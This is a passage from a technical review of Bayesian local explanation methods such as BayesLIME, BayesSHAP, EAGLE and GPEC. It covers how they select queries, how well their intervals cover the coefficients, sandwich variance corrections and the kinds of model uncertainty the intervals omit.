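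Selection can also favour implausible inputs. Suppose the first perturbations of a tumour record keep the radius and the perimeter in proportion. The surrogate then can't separate their effects, and zᵀVz is largest for a candidate with a large radius and a small perimeter. If the pool contains such impossible tumours, a linear rule may pick them first unless the proximity weight excludes them. A generator that perturbs each feature independently would often produce them. Burger perturbed this pair of features, whose correlation is about 0.998. With independent noise, 66% of the perturbations fell in sparsely populated regions of the data, compared with 12% when the noise preserved the correlation.

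### How many queries selection can save

With on/off features, random sampling is hard to beat. If all perturbations are weighted equally and the surrogate has an intercept, the variance of a coefficient is at least 4σ²/n for any choice of n perturbations. Setting each of the d features by a fair coin toss already achieves about 4σ²/(n − d), so the best possible selection saves only about d queries. With 20 features, it saves about 20 queries, whether random sampling would have needed 200 or 2,000. Larger savings require uneven weights or features with continuous values, where the choice includes how far to move each feature as well as which features to change.

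Chugh and colleagues prove two bounds for EAGLE. The first concerns the total information. If every perturbation vector has length at most 1 and every weight is at most 1, the scores π(z) zᵀVz of the first t queries add up to no more than

2d · log(1 + t/d)

The proof adds up the logarithms of the factors by which the determinant shrinks, and uses the fact that the determinant of V⁻¹ is largest when its eigenvalues are all equal. The total information gain, which is half this sum, is therefore at most (d/2) · log(1 + t/d). For 20 features, this bound is 32.6 after 500 queries and 39.3 after 1,000, so the second 500 queries raise it by only about a fifth.

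The bound of order d log t describes diminishing returns. It doesn't show that EAGLE learns faster than other methods, because the proof doesn't use the acquisition rule, so the bound also applies to random queries.

The second bound limits the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimated and the true list of coefficients is at most ν once

t ≥ (1/κ) · [ (β + ‖φ*‖)²/ν² − 1 ]

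β = σ · √(d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ))

Here κ measures how evenly the queries cover the features. After t queries, the smallest eigenvalue of ZᵀWZ must be at least κt. If κ stays constant, the number of queries needed grows linearly with d and with the inverse square of the error.

Whether κ stays constant depends on how the analyst scales the features. If every perturbation vector has length at most 1, as Chugh and colleagues assume, the d eigenvalues of ZᵀWZ add up to at most t. The smallest is therefore at most t/d, so κ is at most 1/d and the number of queries grows at least as fast as d². Unscaled on/off features violate the length assumption, but only the first bound needs it. If coin tosses set these features and the weights are roughly equal, κ is about a quarter of the average weight for any number of features, and the number of queries grows linearly with d.

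This guarantee applies to any set of queries with the same κ, and the paper doesn't prove that EAGLE achieves a larger κ than random sampling. The theorem also assumes that the black box is exactly linear apart from independent random noise. If the black box isn't linear in this way, there is no true φ* in the theorem's sense, and the bound doesn't cover the shift from 0.50 to 0.55.

The evidence for savings is therefore experimental. Chugh and colleagues compare methods by D-efficiency,

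(|V₀|/|Vₜ|)^(1/d)

where V₀ and Vₜ are V before any queries and after t of them. On 50 inputs from each of six datasets, EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to match the D-efficiency that BayesLIME with focused sampling reached at 500. It matched BayesLIME on every input, and the savings ranged from 22% on COMPAS and ImageNet to 38% on an income dataset and one of telescope signals.

D-efficiency measures almost the same thing that EAGLE maximizes. Each query multiplies |V₀|/|Vₜ| by 1 + π(z) zᵀVz, and EAGLE picks the query that makes this factor largest. The result confirms that the greedy algorithm works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are better. D-efficiency is calculated without the black box's outputs, so it can't detect misfit or a wrong coefficient. In the same paper, it also rose when the prior became stronger, which requires no queries.

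At 500 queries, EAGLE's D-efficiency was about 1.5 times that of both BayesLIME and BayLIME. For the same s², that makes its intervals about 18% narrower. BayLIME samples at random and scored about the same as BayesLIME, which suggests that BayesLIME's focused sampling gained little over random sampling by this measure. That agrees with the two-feature example, where ignoring the candidate's weight gave worse results.

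A second comparison measured how much repeated runs agreed on the signs and ranking of the features. EAGLE matched BayesLIME's 500-query score after 60 to 240 queries on most inputs, though on some it never did. This measure at least uses the answers, but a rule that always picks the top candidates makes the samples of different runs more alike, so their explanations can agree more without being closer to the infinite-sample coefficients. Repeating the L1 comparison of Slack and colleagues with all the methods would be a stronger test.

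Covert and Lee's simple pairing method may save more queries than either linear rule. It queries every perturbation together with its complement, which cut the number of samples for KernelSHAP by a factor of about nine. Pairing works by reducing the effect of the misfit. In the two-feature example with equal weights, the surrogate's errors are +0.075 for "both" and "neither" and −0.075 for the other two patterns. The two members of a pair have the same error but opposite feature settings, so their errors cancel in the coefficients. Any sample that contains both pairs gives exactly 0.45, even if one pair appears more often than the other.

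Pairing also leaves the infinite-sample coefficients unchanged, because the complement of a coin-toss perturbation is itself a coin-toss perturbation. LIME's proximity weights usually differ between a perturbation and its complement, which makes the cancellation incomplete. Pairing may therefore help LIME less than KernelSHAP, which gives both the same weight.

### When choosing costs more than querying

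Scoring candidates takes time. Chugh and colleagues timed explanations of a random forest with 100 trees, trained on COMPAS:

| Method | 50 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.03 s | 0.11 s |
| EAGLE | 0.65 s | 8.2 s |
| BayesLIME with focused sampling | 1.0 s | 14.6 s |
| UnRAvEL | 68 s | 102 s |

Selecting queries does not save time for this black box. LIME's running times imply that an additional query takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so LIME could run more than 40,000 queries in the 8.2 seconds that EAGLE takes. Going from 500 queries to 40,000 would make the intervals about nine times narrower, whereas EAGLE's higher D-efficiency makes them 18% narrower.

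By the same figures, EAGLE's 390 queries on COMPAS would take about 6.3 seconds, nearly all of it overhead. If random sampling does about as well as focused sampling, they replace 500 queries made without selection. Saving those 110 queries makes up for the overhead if each query takes more than about 0.06 seconds. At the five queries a second that Zhao and colleagues managed on photographs, the 110 queries would take 22 seconds, so EAGLE is worthwhile. On the faster hardware that Chugh and colleagues used, a complete EAGLE run with 500 queries to an ImageNet classifier took 7.1 seconds. Each query therefore took at most 0.014 seconds, and the 110 queries saved on ImageNet would have taken at most 1.6 seconds. The case for selection is clearer if each query costs money or if a provider limits how many a user can make.

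Much of the overhead looks avoidable. BayesLIME took 34.7 seconds for the same number of queries to the same ImageNet classifier, although its formula needs almost the same arithmetic as EAGLE's. Scoring 1,000 candidates with 50 features takes a few million multiplications, which a modern processor does in milliseconds, so the gap between the two methods must come mostly from their implementations rather than their acquisition rules. Chugh and colleagues found that pools of 100 candidates worked about as well as pools of 2,000. UnRAvEL is slower for a better reason, since it refits a Gaussian process and searches a continuous space before every query.

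For on/off features, the overhead can almost disappear. If the proximity weight depends only on how many features are off, EAGLE chooses the same perturbations for every input with the same number of features. An analyst could compute one list of 300 patterns for 20 superpixels and use it for every photograph. Repeated runs on a deterministic classifier would then agree perfectly because they would use the same patterns, so their agreement would no longer indicate how precise the coefficients are.

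## Do the 95% intervals contain the surrogate's coefficients 95% of the time?

Better-chosen queries and larger samples both narrow an interval, but a narrower interval helps only if it still contains the infinite-sample coefficient. To check this, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how many contained the coefficients that the same method produced from 10,000. They ran the test on COMPAS, German Credit (a dataset of loan applicants), MNIST and ImageNet.

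| Method | Lowest coverage | Change in width needed for 95% | Highest coverage | Change in width needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME | 91.4% | 14% wider | 97.2% | 11% narrower |
| BayesSHAP | 87.9% | 26% wider | 98.4% | 19% narrower |

The width columns show how much the intervals would have to widen or narrow to reach 95% coverage, assuming that the errors are normal and centred on zero. Under that assumption, BayesLIME's intervals were about the right size everywhere. BayesSHAP's were less reliable, and where coverage was 87.9%, they missed more than twice as often as 95% intervals should.

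The reference values are also estimates, but their error barely affects the comparison. A coefficient estimated from 10,000 perturbations has about a tenth of the sampling error of one estimated from 100, so it adds only about 1% to the variance of the difference between the two.

More importantly, the reference comes from the same kernel, perturbation scheme and linear surrogate as the interval, so the test misses any error that the short and long runs share. In the spam example, an interval around 0.4 for the word "free" would count as a success, even though deleting the word lowers the score by 0.8. The test measures how well 100 perturbations predict the coefficients from 10,000, not how well those coefficients describe the black box.

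Slack and colleagues also tested BayesLIME on a function of two variables with a different linear formula in each quadrant. They treated each quadrant's coefficients as the truth and plotted each explanation's error against the width of its widest interval. Explanations with narrower intervals were closer to the truth. Wide intervals are therefore a useful warning sign, but this result doesn't show that the intervals are calibrated. If every interval were a tenth as wide, the plot would have the same shape, but most of the intervals would miss the true coefficients.

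### A good average can hide a poor interval

Coverage averaged over many features can be close to 95% even when the intervals for the most important feature contain its coefficient much less often. The prior makes this likely, because it pulls large coefficients further towards zero than small ones.

For example, suppose the two-feature black box also has a third feature, which it ignores, and we choose 100 perturbations by coin tosses and give each a weight of 1. All three intervals have a half-width of about 0.036, and the standard deviation of each estimate between runs is about 0.014.

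| Feature | Infinite-sample coefficient | Average estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.433 | 91% |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.337 | 94% |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 99% |

The average coverage is about 95%, but the interval for the first feature misses its coefficient almost twice as often as it should, and the interval for the irrelevant feature hardly ever does. In an image with 20 patches, most of which have little effect, those patches would dominate the average. Coverage can also vary between inputs. If it were 99% for 90% of the inputs and 59% for the rest, the average would again be 95%.

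Testing each feature's coverage separately needs no more queries than the original test. An analyst can split the 10,000 reference perturbations into 100 batches of 100, compute an interval for each feature from each batch, and count how many of a feature's intervals contain its coefficient. Each feature's coverage would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a feature whose coverage is only 80%.

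### Changing the prior on the noise

In BayesLIME's prior on the error variance, σ₀² is a guess at the variance, weighted as if it came from n₀ observations. Slack and colleagues normally set σ₀² and n₀ to nearly zero, but in an appendix they varied them for MNIST images of the digit 4 and measured the coverage of the 95% intervals.

| σ₀² | n₀ = 0.00001 | n₀ = 0.1 | n₀ = 1 | n₀ = 10 | n₀ = 100 |
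|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.7% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 94.2% | 72.2% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They concluded that the calibration is "not very sensitive" to these settings. That is fair for the left-hand columns, where the prior has little weight, but across the whole grid only 11 of the 25 values are within two percentage points of 95%, and nine are exactly 100%.

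The prior enters through the scale of the posterior for σ², which is

(n₀σ₀² + ns²) / (n₀ + n)

The scale is an average of the guess and the estimate from the data, weighted by how many observations each is worth. With n₀, σ₀² and n all at 100, the scale is about 50, which implies a typical error of about 7 for an output that can only lie between 0 and 1. If the weights are equal, each interval extends about 2.8 to either side, and a coefficient for a probability can't exceed 1 in size, so the interval contains every possible value. Its coverage is perfect but it is uninformative, so a coverage figure should be reported with the average width.

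The intervals in the top right corner fail in the opposite way, by containing the coefficients too rarely. The prior there acts like 100 observations with almost no error, which halves the estimated variance and makes the intervals narrower by a factor of √2. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, coverage would fall from 95.7% to about 85%, but it fell to 72.2%.

A systematic error could explain the difference. If the estimates were typically off by a little over half of the original half-width, with modest scatter around that, coverage would be close to 95.7% at full width and close to 72.2% at the reduced width. The prior on the coefficients could cause such an error by shrinking the estimates. If the error is systematic, the good result at the default settings would be partly luck, because the intervals would happen to be wide enough to cover the bias as well as the random error.

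The default settings cause a smaller problem, often making the intervals too narrow. A regression with 20 coefficients fits some of the noise, so with 100 equally weighted queries the squared residuals add up to about 80σ² instead of 100σ². Textbook least squares corrects for this by dividing by 80. BayesLIME adds the squared coefficients and then divides by 100. This would make up the missing 20σ² if each coefficient were about as large as σ, but they are often smaller. If σ² is 0.02 and each coefficient is 0.05, the squared coefficients add only 0.05 of the missing 0.4. The intervals are then 9% too narrow, and coverage falls to about 93%.

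### Why uneven weights make intervals too narrow

A larger error can come from the proximity weights. LIME uses these weights to set how much each perturbation counts in a local explanation. BayesLIME treats the same weights as precisions, which implies larger errors where the weight is small, but a black box need not produce that pattern.

To see the effect, leave out the prior and write e for the misfit on a perturbation, the gap between the black box's output and the infinite-sample surrogate. The error of the estimated coefficients is

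φ̂ − φ* = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWe

Its covariance over repeated random samples is approximately

(ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ · (Σ π²e² zzᵀ) · (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹

Now suppose the misfit has the same average square, τ², everywhere, whatever the weight and whichever features are on. Suppose also that the weights are unrelated to the features, and let M be the average of zzᵀ. For a large sample:

- ZᵀWZ is about nπ̄M, where π̄ is the mean weight.
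- The middle sum is about n · mean(π²) · τ²M.
- The actual covariance is therefore about (τ²/n) · [mean(π²)/π̄²] · M⁻¹.
- BayesLIME's s² is about π̄τ² and its V is about M⁻¹/(nπ̄), so the covariance it reports is (τ²/n) · M⁻¹.

BayesLIME thus understates the variance by the factor

mean(π²)/π̄² = 1 + CV²

where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation divided by their mean. The reported covariance is what n equally weighted queries would give. The weighted fit has only the precision of n/(1 + CV²) of them, because the heavily weighted queries dominate it.

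If half the perturbations have a weight of 1 and the other half have a weight near 0, the regression effectively uses half the sample. The estimated variance is then too small by a factor of 2, so the intervals are too narrow by a factor of √2.

| Weights | Variance understated by | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 95% |
| LIME's default for a table with ten columns | 1.01 | 95% |
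| Half 1, half nearly 0 | 2 | 83% |
| 20 features, weight halved for each missing one | 6.6 | 56% |

(In the last row the weights depend on the features, so the factor comes from the full covariance formula. The shortcut 1 + CV² would give 8.2.)

The problem barely arises with LIME's default kernel for tables, which is very wide, or with the default in tint's Bayesian LIME. The time_interpret documentation, *Attribution Methods*, gives the latter as an exponential kernel of width 1 on the cosine distance between the inputs. With this kernel, an image with half of its 20 similar patches switched off would still have a weight above 0.9. The intervals become unreliable when an analyst narrows the kernel to make the explanation more local.

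BayesLIME's assumption can also be right. If the squared misfit is inversely proportional to the weight, the factor is 1 however uneven the weights are. The two-feature black box comes close when both features of the explained input are on and each missing feature halves the weight. The surrogate is then off by 0.033 with both features on, 0.067 with one and 0.133 with none. For 100 queries spread evenly over the patterns, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0141 for the first coefficient, and the actual value is 0.0140.

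The misfit can also be worst near the instance being explained, as it was for Burger's surrogates on a decision boundary. The factor is then larger than 1 + CV².

Treating misfit as noise does not by itself make the intervals wrong if the weights are equal and each feature is set by a coin toss. A feature coded as ±0.5 always has the same square, so the variance of its coefficient doesn't depend on which perturbations have the large errors. The assumption that the errors are independent can still fail. With Covert and Lee's complementary pairs, the errors in the two-feature example cancel and every run that includes both pairs gives 0.45, yet the formula still gives a margin of about ±0.03 after 100 queries. Coverage is then 100%, and the interval is wider than it needs to be because the formula doesn't account for the pairing.

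### The sandwich variance

The standard remedy for errors of unknown and unequal size is to use the full covariance formula with each query's residual in place of its unknown misfit. This estimate is called the sandwich variance because the sum of squared residuals sits between two copies of the same matrix. It needs no extra queries and only a line or two of code.

In a small example, the two-feature black box again has a third feature, this time a large patch of background that it ignores. The kernel measures distance in pixels, so greying out this patch cuts the weight from 1 to 0.1. An analyst queries each of the eight patterns 25 times, 200 queries in all, and codes the features as ±0.5. The surrogate is off by 0.075 on every pattern, so the squared misfit is always 0.005625. The mean weight is 0.55 and the mean squared weight is 0.505.

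For the first feature, the outer term is 200 × 0.55 × 0.25 = 27.5, and the middle term is 200 × 0.505 × 0.005625 × 0.25 = 0.142. The sandwich variance is therefore 0.142/27.5², or 0.000188. BayesLIME's formula without its prior has an s² of 0.55 × 0.005625 = 0.0031, which gives a variance of 0.0031/27.5, or 0.000113. The sandwich variance is larger by a factor of 1.67, which equals 0.505/0.55².

| Variance formula | 95% interval | Coverage in random samples |
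|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME without the prior | 0.450 ± 0.021 | 87% |
| Squared errors divided by total weight | 0.450 ± 0.028 | 96% |
| Sandwich | 0.450 ± 0.027 | 95% |

The middle row follows Moore and Schneider's convention. If the misfit is equally large everywhere and no weight exceeds 1, this convention never makes the intervals too narrow, but it can make them far too wide. If every weight were 0.01, they would be ten times as wide as necessary. By contrast, the sandwich variance doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by the same number.

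Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, gives Bayesians a reason to use the sandwich covariance, even though it is a frequentist correction. When the assumed model is wrong, the posterior in a large sample still concentrates around the best-fitting parameters, which here are the infinite-sample coefficients. But its spread comes from the assumed model, while the sandwich covariance measures how much the estimate actually varies. Müller shows that replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre and the sandwich covariance leads to decisions with lower average loss in large samples. For a local surrogate, the assumed model is practically always wrong, because a deterministic black box has no noise.

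The sandwich estimator is less accurate in small samples, because a query with a large weight pulls the fitted surrogate towards itself and makes its own residual too small. A common correction divides each residual by 1 − π(z)zᵀVz before squaring it. EAGLE scores candidates with the same quantity, π(z)zᵀVz, but here it is computed after the query is in the sample. If an analyst queries complementary pairs, the calculation also has to add the two contributions of each pair before squaring, so that errors that cancel in the estimate also cancel in the variance.

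No variance formula can correct for a pattern that is absent from the sample. If every output in a run with the five-patch image classifier is 0.9, all the residuals are zero, and the sandwich formula gives an interval of zero width around the wrong value. The sandwich formula also doesn't correct for the prior's shrinkage, which shifts the centre of the interval without changing its width.

### How BayesSHAP's weights enter

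Shapley weights are much more uneven than LIME's, so the reliability of BayesSHAP's intervals depends on how an implementation draws its perturbations. A tutorial for SHAP, the software library for KernelSHAP and related methods, lists every subset of the features once and gives each an explicit weight. With ten features, a subset with one feature on has a weight of 0.1, about seventy times the 0.0014 for a subset with five on. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight in theory, and the tutorial uses 10,000 instead. The uneven weights are harmless here because a complete list has no sampling error and needs no interval.

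Explicitly weighting perturbations drawn by coin toss would work very badly. For 20 features, excluding the empty and full subsets, 1 + CV² is about 2,400. The most heavily weighted perturbations have exactly one feature on or exactly one off, and coin tosses produce one of these about once in 26,000 draws, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none.

Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, avoids this by building the weights into the sampling probabilities. Its KernelSHAP code first draws the number of features to switch on, k out of d, with a probability proportional to 1/(k(d − k)), then picks a random subset of that size. With 20 features, about 30% of the draws have exactly one feature on or exactly one off. Each sampled subset gets a weight of 1. The code also queries the model once on the empty subset and once on the full subset, giving each a weight of 1,000,000.

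Tint extends Captum, and according to time_interpret, Tint's Bayesian version only replaces the linear regression with a Bayesian one. The two enormous weights barely distort the intervals, because they force the surrogate to fit those two points almost exactly. The misfit there is therefore close to zero, and the remaining queries all have equal weight.

But they would ruin a forecast of how many queries to run, because tint's perturbations-to-go function divides by the mean weight. With two weights of 1,000,000 in a sample of 100, the mean is about 20,000 instead of 1, so the forecast would be about 20,000 times too small.

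Equal weights don't guarantee correct coverage here, because some draws are more informative than others. Once the two extreme points fix the sum of the coefficients, a perturbation with k of the d features on provides information about the differences between the coefficients in proportion to k(d − k), which is largest when half the features are on. The surrogate is exact at both extremes, so its misfit may well be largest in the middle too. If the squared misfit also grows in proportion to k(d − k), the formula understates the variance by a factor of 1.31 for 20 features, and a 95% interval has a coverage of about 91%. That is in the range of the lower figures for BayesSHAP, though the test that produced them doesn't show whether uneven misfit, the prior or the sampling scheme was responsible. The sandwich variance would correct for uneven misfit.

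### Intervals from software, and narrower intervals

An implementation can lose coverage even when the formula is right. Tint draws only as many posterior samples as there were queries, 25 by default for its Bayesian KernelSHAP, and takes the 95th percentile of their distances from the centre. With 25 draws, that percentile lies between the second and third largest distances, and the resulting interval holds on average only about 92% of the posterior. With 100 draws, it holds about 94%. Drawing 10,000 samples, as Slack and colleagues did, removes the error and takes little computation, since sampling requires no queries.

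Published comparisons often treat a narrower interval as an improvement in itself. Chugh and colleagues plot 90% credible intervals for feature importance in individual predictions from German Credit and an income dataset, and find EAGLE's narrower than those of BayesLIME and BayLIME for every feature. They take this as evidence of better uncertainty estimates, but report only the intervals' widths, not their coverage. Two parts of EAGLE's design could lower coverage. Its acquisition rule can shift the coefficients the estimates converge to, and its prior is much stronger than BayesLIME's, with a precision equal to the number of features instead of 1.

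The prior could shrink the coefficients substantially for the ImageNet photographs, which have 50 patches and 500 queries each. As a rough calculation, if the patches were on half the time and the average weight were 0.5, the data would supply 500 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5 units of evidence per coefficient and the prior would supply 50, so the prior would shrink every coefficient by about 44%. With an s of 0.1, a patch whose infinite-sample coefficient is 0.10 would typically get an estimate of 0.056 with a 90% interval of ±0.016, which lies entirely below 0.10.

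## What uncertainty about the model do the intervals leave out?

The coverage tests checked whether the intervals contained the coefficients the surrogate would have with infinitely many samples. They could instead have used the black box's actual local behaviour as the target. For a smooth black box with continuous features, this is the derivative of the output with respect to the feature.

### Testing intervals against known derivatives

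Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, ran such a test on a function whose derivatives they could calculate. They assumed that the analyst has only a fixed list of inputs and outputs and can't run new queries, for example because of cost or privacy rules. The function was

S = sin(a·x₁) · cos(b·x₂) · tan(1/(1 + (x₁ − x₂)²))

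where x₁ and x₂ lie between −5 and 5, and a and b are categorical features with the values 1, 2 and 3. (The paper describes the function as approaching infinity in places, but the tangent's argument never exceeds 1, so S stays between −1.56 and 1.56.)

Their method works as follows:

1. Find the m points in the dataset closest to the explained input.
2. Fit a polynomial of degree k to these points.
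3. Use the polynomial's derivative at the explained input as the feature importance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times on random subsets of the m points, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Step 4 is a form of the bootstrap, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate by recomputing it on resampled data.

BayesLIME used the same 2,000 points and could also fit polynomials of up to degree 4. Ahn and colleagues varied m, k and the subset size, and recorded the average width and coverage of the intervals for x₁. BayesLIME's intervals covered the true derivative less than 80% of the time unless they were impractically wide. The coverage of classical regression intervals also levelled off at about 80%, while the bootstrap's coverage kept rising as its intervals widened.

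BayesLIME's intervals can cover the surrogate's coefficients 91% to 97% of the time and still miss the black box's derivative. Suppose the black box is sin(x) and the explained input is x = 0, where the derivative is 1. If a straight line is fitted to points drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, its slope approaches 0.90 as the number of points grows, and 100 points determine that slope to within about ±0.01. A correctly calibrated 95% interval therefore contains 0.90 in 95% of runs and almost never contains 1.

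An analyst with free access to the model can query closer to the input. When the queries fall between −0.1 and 0.1, the slope is 0.999 with a margin of about ±0.0001. The interval still misses the derivative, but by too little to matter. A fixed dataset doesn't allow this, because even if the 64 nearest of the 2,000 points come from all nine combinations of a and b, they reach about one unit in every direction, and sin(3x₁) completes a full cycle in 2.1 units. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that BayesLIME assumes unlimited queries. They wanted to show that such methods may be inappropriate without model access, not that the bootstrap is always better.

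Misfit may not explain the whole shortfall. A fourth-degree polynomial in two continuous features and two binary ones has 41 coefficients. If BayesLIME fits it to 64 points, only 23 degrees of freedom are left, but BayesLIME still divides the sum of squared residuals by 64. Ignoring the prior, this alone would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 76%, even if the polynomial were correct.

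The bootstrap doesn't remove misfit either. In the sine example, every subset of the points gives a slope near 0.90, so the bootstrap range also excludes 1. Ahn and colleagues note that a line fitted across too wide a stretch of a sine wave flattens towards zero, and the bootstrap interval then narrows as the estimate gets worse. The width also depends on the share c of the points in each subset. With many more points than coefficients, the spread between subsets is about √((1 − c)/c) times the real sampling error, or about a third of the error for c = 0.9 and one and a half times the error for c = 0.3. Ahn and colleagues avoid the term "confidence interval" for their ranges and suggest choosing the settings to get a desired width. On a real black box, the analyst can't check the coverage that width gives.

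### When neighbouring inputs get different explanations

Two similar inputs can have very different explanations if the boundary between the classes bends a lot near them. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, illustrate this with two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same predicted diagnosis, but different top features. BayesLIME could put a narrow interval around each patient's coefficients without indicating that the explanation fails for the other patient.

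Their method, GPEC, treats feature importance as an unknown function of the input. It models this function with a Gaussian process, fitted to explanations of many inputs:

E(x) = H(x) + η

E(x) is the reported importance of one feature at input x, H is the underlying function and η is the estimation error. BayesLIME's posterior variance can serve as the variance of η. The Gaussian process's kernel determines how much the explanation of one input reveals about the explanation of another, and GPEC computes it from the decision boundary:

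1. Sample points on the boundary, where the classifier's output is 0.5.
2. Estimate the distance d between each pair of these points, measured along the boundary.
3. Convert each distance into a similarity, exp(−λd).
4. For two inputs, average these similarities over all pairs, giving more weight to boundary points near each input.

A winding boundary has longer paths between its points, which lowers the similarity. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a flat piece of boundary always does so. (Their abstract states the reverse, apparently by mistake.)

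With one explained neighbour, and similarities scaled so that identical inputs score 1, GPEC's variance is

1 − k²/(1 + σ²)

where k is the similarity and σ² is the neighbour's estimation variance. If σ² is 0.01, the variance is 0.20 for a k of 0.9 and 0.75 for a k of 0.5. Unlimited queries would reduce σ² to zero, but the two variances would only fall to 0.19 and 0.75. GPEC thus includes an uncertainty that BayesLIME's interval leaves out and that further queries for the same explanations can't remove.

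To test GPEC, Hill and colleagues trained classifiers with increasing regularisation, which should simplify their decision boundaries, and measured each method's average uncertainty. The table shows how much that uncertainty fell from the least to the most regularised classifier.

| Dataset | GPEC | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 26% | 2% | 0% |
| Online Shoppers | 56% | 5% | 0% |
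| German Credit | 91% | 47% | 5% |
| MNIST | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83% | 74% | 77% |

GPEC responded most on the tabular data, but on the two image datasets BayesLIME and BayesSHAP responded about as strongly. Hill and colleagues suggest that regularising the neural networks also made the explanations more stable. A likely reason is that a linear surrogate fits a smoother network better, which reduces s and narrows the intervals. BayesLIME's uncertainty therefore reflects complexity, but only the part that makes the surrogate fit its own perturbations poorly. On an artificial boundary that oscillates faster towards the centre, GPEC's uncertainty was highest at the centre, while BayesLIME's and BayesSHAP's barely varied.

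These tests show that GPEC's uncertainty follows the complexity of the boundary, which is what its kernel was designed to do. They don't measure whether explanations with a high GPEC variance are further from the black box's local behaviour. The formula also can't show how wrong a coefficient might be, because it doesn't use the importances and its boundary term is the same for every feature. Its starting variance of 1 has no units, whereas BayesLIME's variance is in squared units of the output, so switching the output from probabilities to percentages would change their relative size. GPEC is better suited to flagging inputs with fragile explanations than to estimating a coefficient's margin of error.

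Hill and colleagues report that their method, once trained, takes 0.11 seconds for 100 census inputs, compared with 91 seconds for BayesLIME. The 0.11 seconds excludes the time needed to sample the model's decision boundary and explain the training inputs.

### Choices that stay fixed inside one interval

BayesLIME computes every interval with the kernel width, the features and their replacement values held fixed. Changing any of these can move a coefficient much further than the interval indicates.

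The three kernels in the spam example gave "free" coefficients of 0.4, 0.64 and nearly 0.8. If an analyst considers all three kernels equally reasonable, the choice of kernel adds a standard deviation of about 0.16, which more queries would not reduce. Listing the three coefficients separately is more informative than averaging over the kernels and reporting one wide interval, because the coefficients describe the model's response to changes of different sizes to the message.

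The choice of features has a similar effect. If the analyst treats "free prize" as one feature instead of two, its coefficient is 0.8 and the misfit disappears.

Replacement values matter most when the model has thresholds. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who earns more than 30,000, and the applicant earns 50,000. Replacing the applicant's income with 35,000 changes nothing, so income has zero importance, but replacing it with 0 makes the model reject the applicant, so income is decisive. Both results could have an interval of almost zero width.

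Replacement can also produce inputs on which the model's probabilities are unreliable. An image classifier trained on intact photographs may be far too confident about photographs with half their patches greyed out. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proves that poor calibration on perturbed inputs can directly distort a local explanation. BayesLIME's interval would still be correct about how the classifier responds to grey patches, but that response may have little to do with why it recognised the intact photograph.

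A dishonest developer could exploit the same gap. Slack and colleagues warn that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP will probably be vulnerable to the attacks that fool LIME and SHAP if they use the same perturbations. These attacks use a model that distinguishes artificial inputs from real ones. For example, a lending model could reject real applicants because of their sex but score perturbations by income alone. BayesLIME would then find a coefficient near zero for sex. If the income rule were linear, the interval would be very narrow and the error density at zero very high, so both of BayesLIME's quality measures would make the misleading explanation look reliable.

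### When the black box is itself an estimate

Different training data would have produced a different model with different explanations. BayesLIME's intervals don't include this uncertainty, because the method explains one fixed model.

Peltola (2018), in *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections*, addresses this uncertainty for Bayesian models, which have a posterior distribution over their parameters. The method, KL-LIME, draws many parameter settings from this posterior and fits a surrogate to each by minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the surrogate's. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The spread of the surrogates' coefficients then reflects the uncertainty about the model's parameters.

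Peltola applied KL-LIME to a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, using 100 versions of the network and 1,000 perturbations. For an 8 that the network had misread as a 3, the versions disagreed most about the left side of the upper loop, where an 8 differs from a 3. More perturbations wouldn't resolve this disagreement, though more training data might. KL-LIME's spread may also leave out the uncertainty that BayesLIME measures. If all the surrogates use the same perturbations, an unlucky sample affects them all in a similar way and adds little to the spread.

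An analyst can combine the two sources of uncertainty by running BayesLIME on every version of the model. The total variance is the average posterior variance plus the variance of the coefficients between versions. If the coefficient for income varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.08, and each posterior has a standard deviation of 0.02, the total standard deviation is 0.082. Four times as many queries would only reduce it to 0.081.

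Rerunning LIME on several networks mixes uncertainty about the model with the randomness of LIME's sampling. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (2024) did this with ensembles on California house prices and found that explanations varied more across networks for LIME than for guided backpropagation, which calculates importance from the network's gradients. The study attributes this to disagreement between the individual explanations, but some of the variation may come from LIME's random perturbations, which guided backpropagation doesn't use.

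*Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) treats the Shapley values of Gaussian process models as random quantities. Its GP-SHAP method includes the model's predictive uncertainty in the explanation, and the BayesGP-SHAP variant also includes the error from estimating the Shapley values. Other models have no equally settled approach. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that attributions should reflect uncertainty from training but calls a principled framework for this an open problem.

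Whether this uncertainty belongs in the interval depends on the question. A rejected applicant wants to know why the bank's current model rejected the application, so other models the bank might have trained are irrelevant. But a researcher who uses the explanation to learn whether income predicts repayment needs to account for them.

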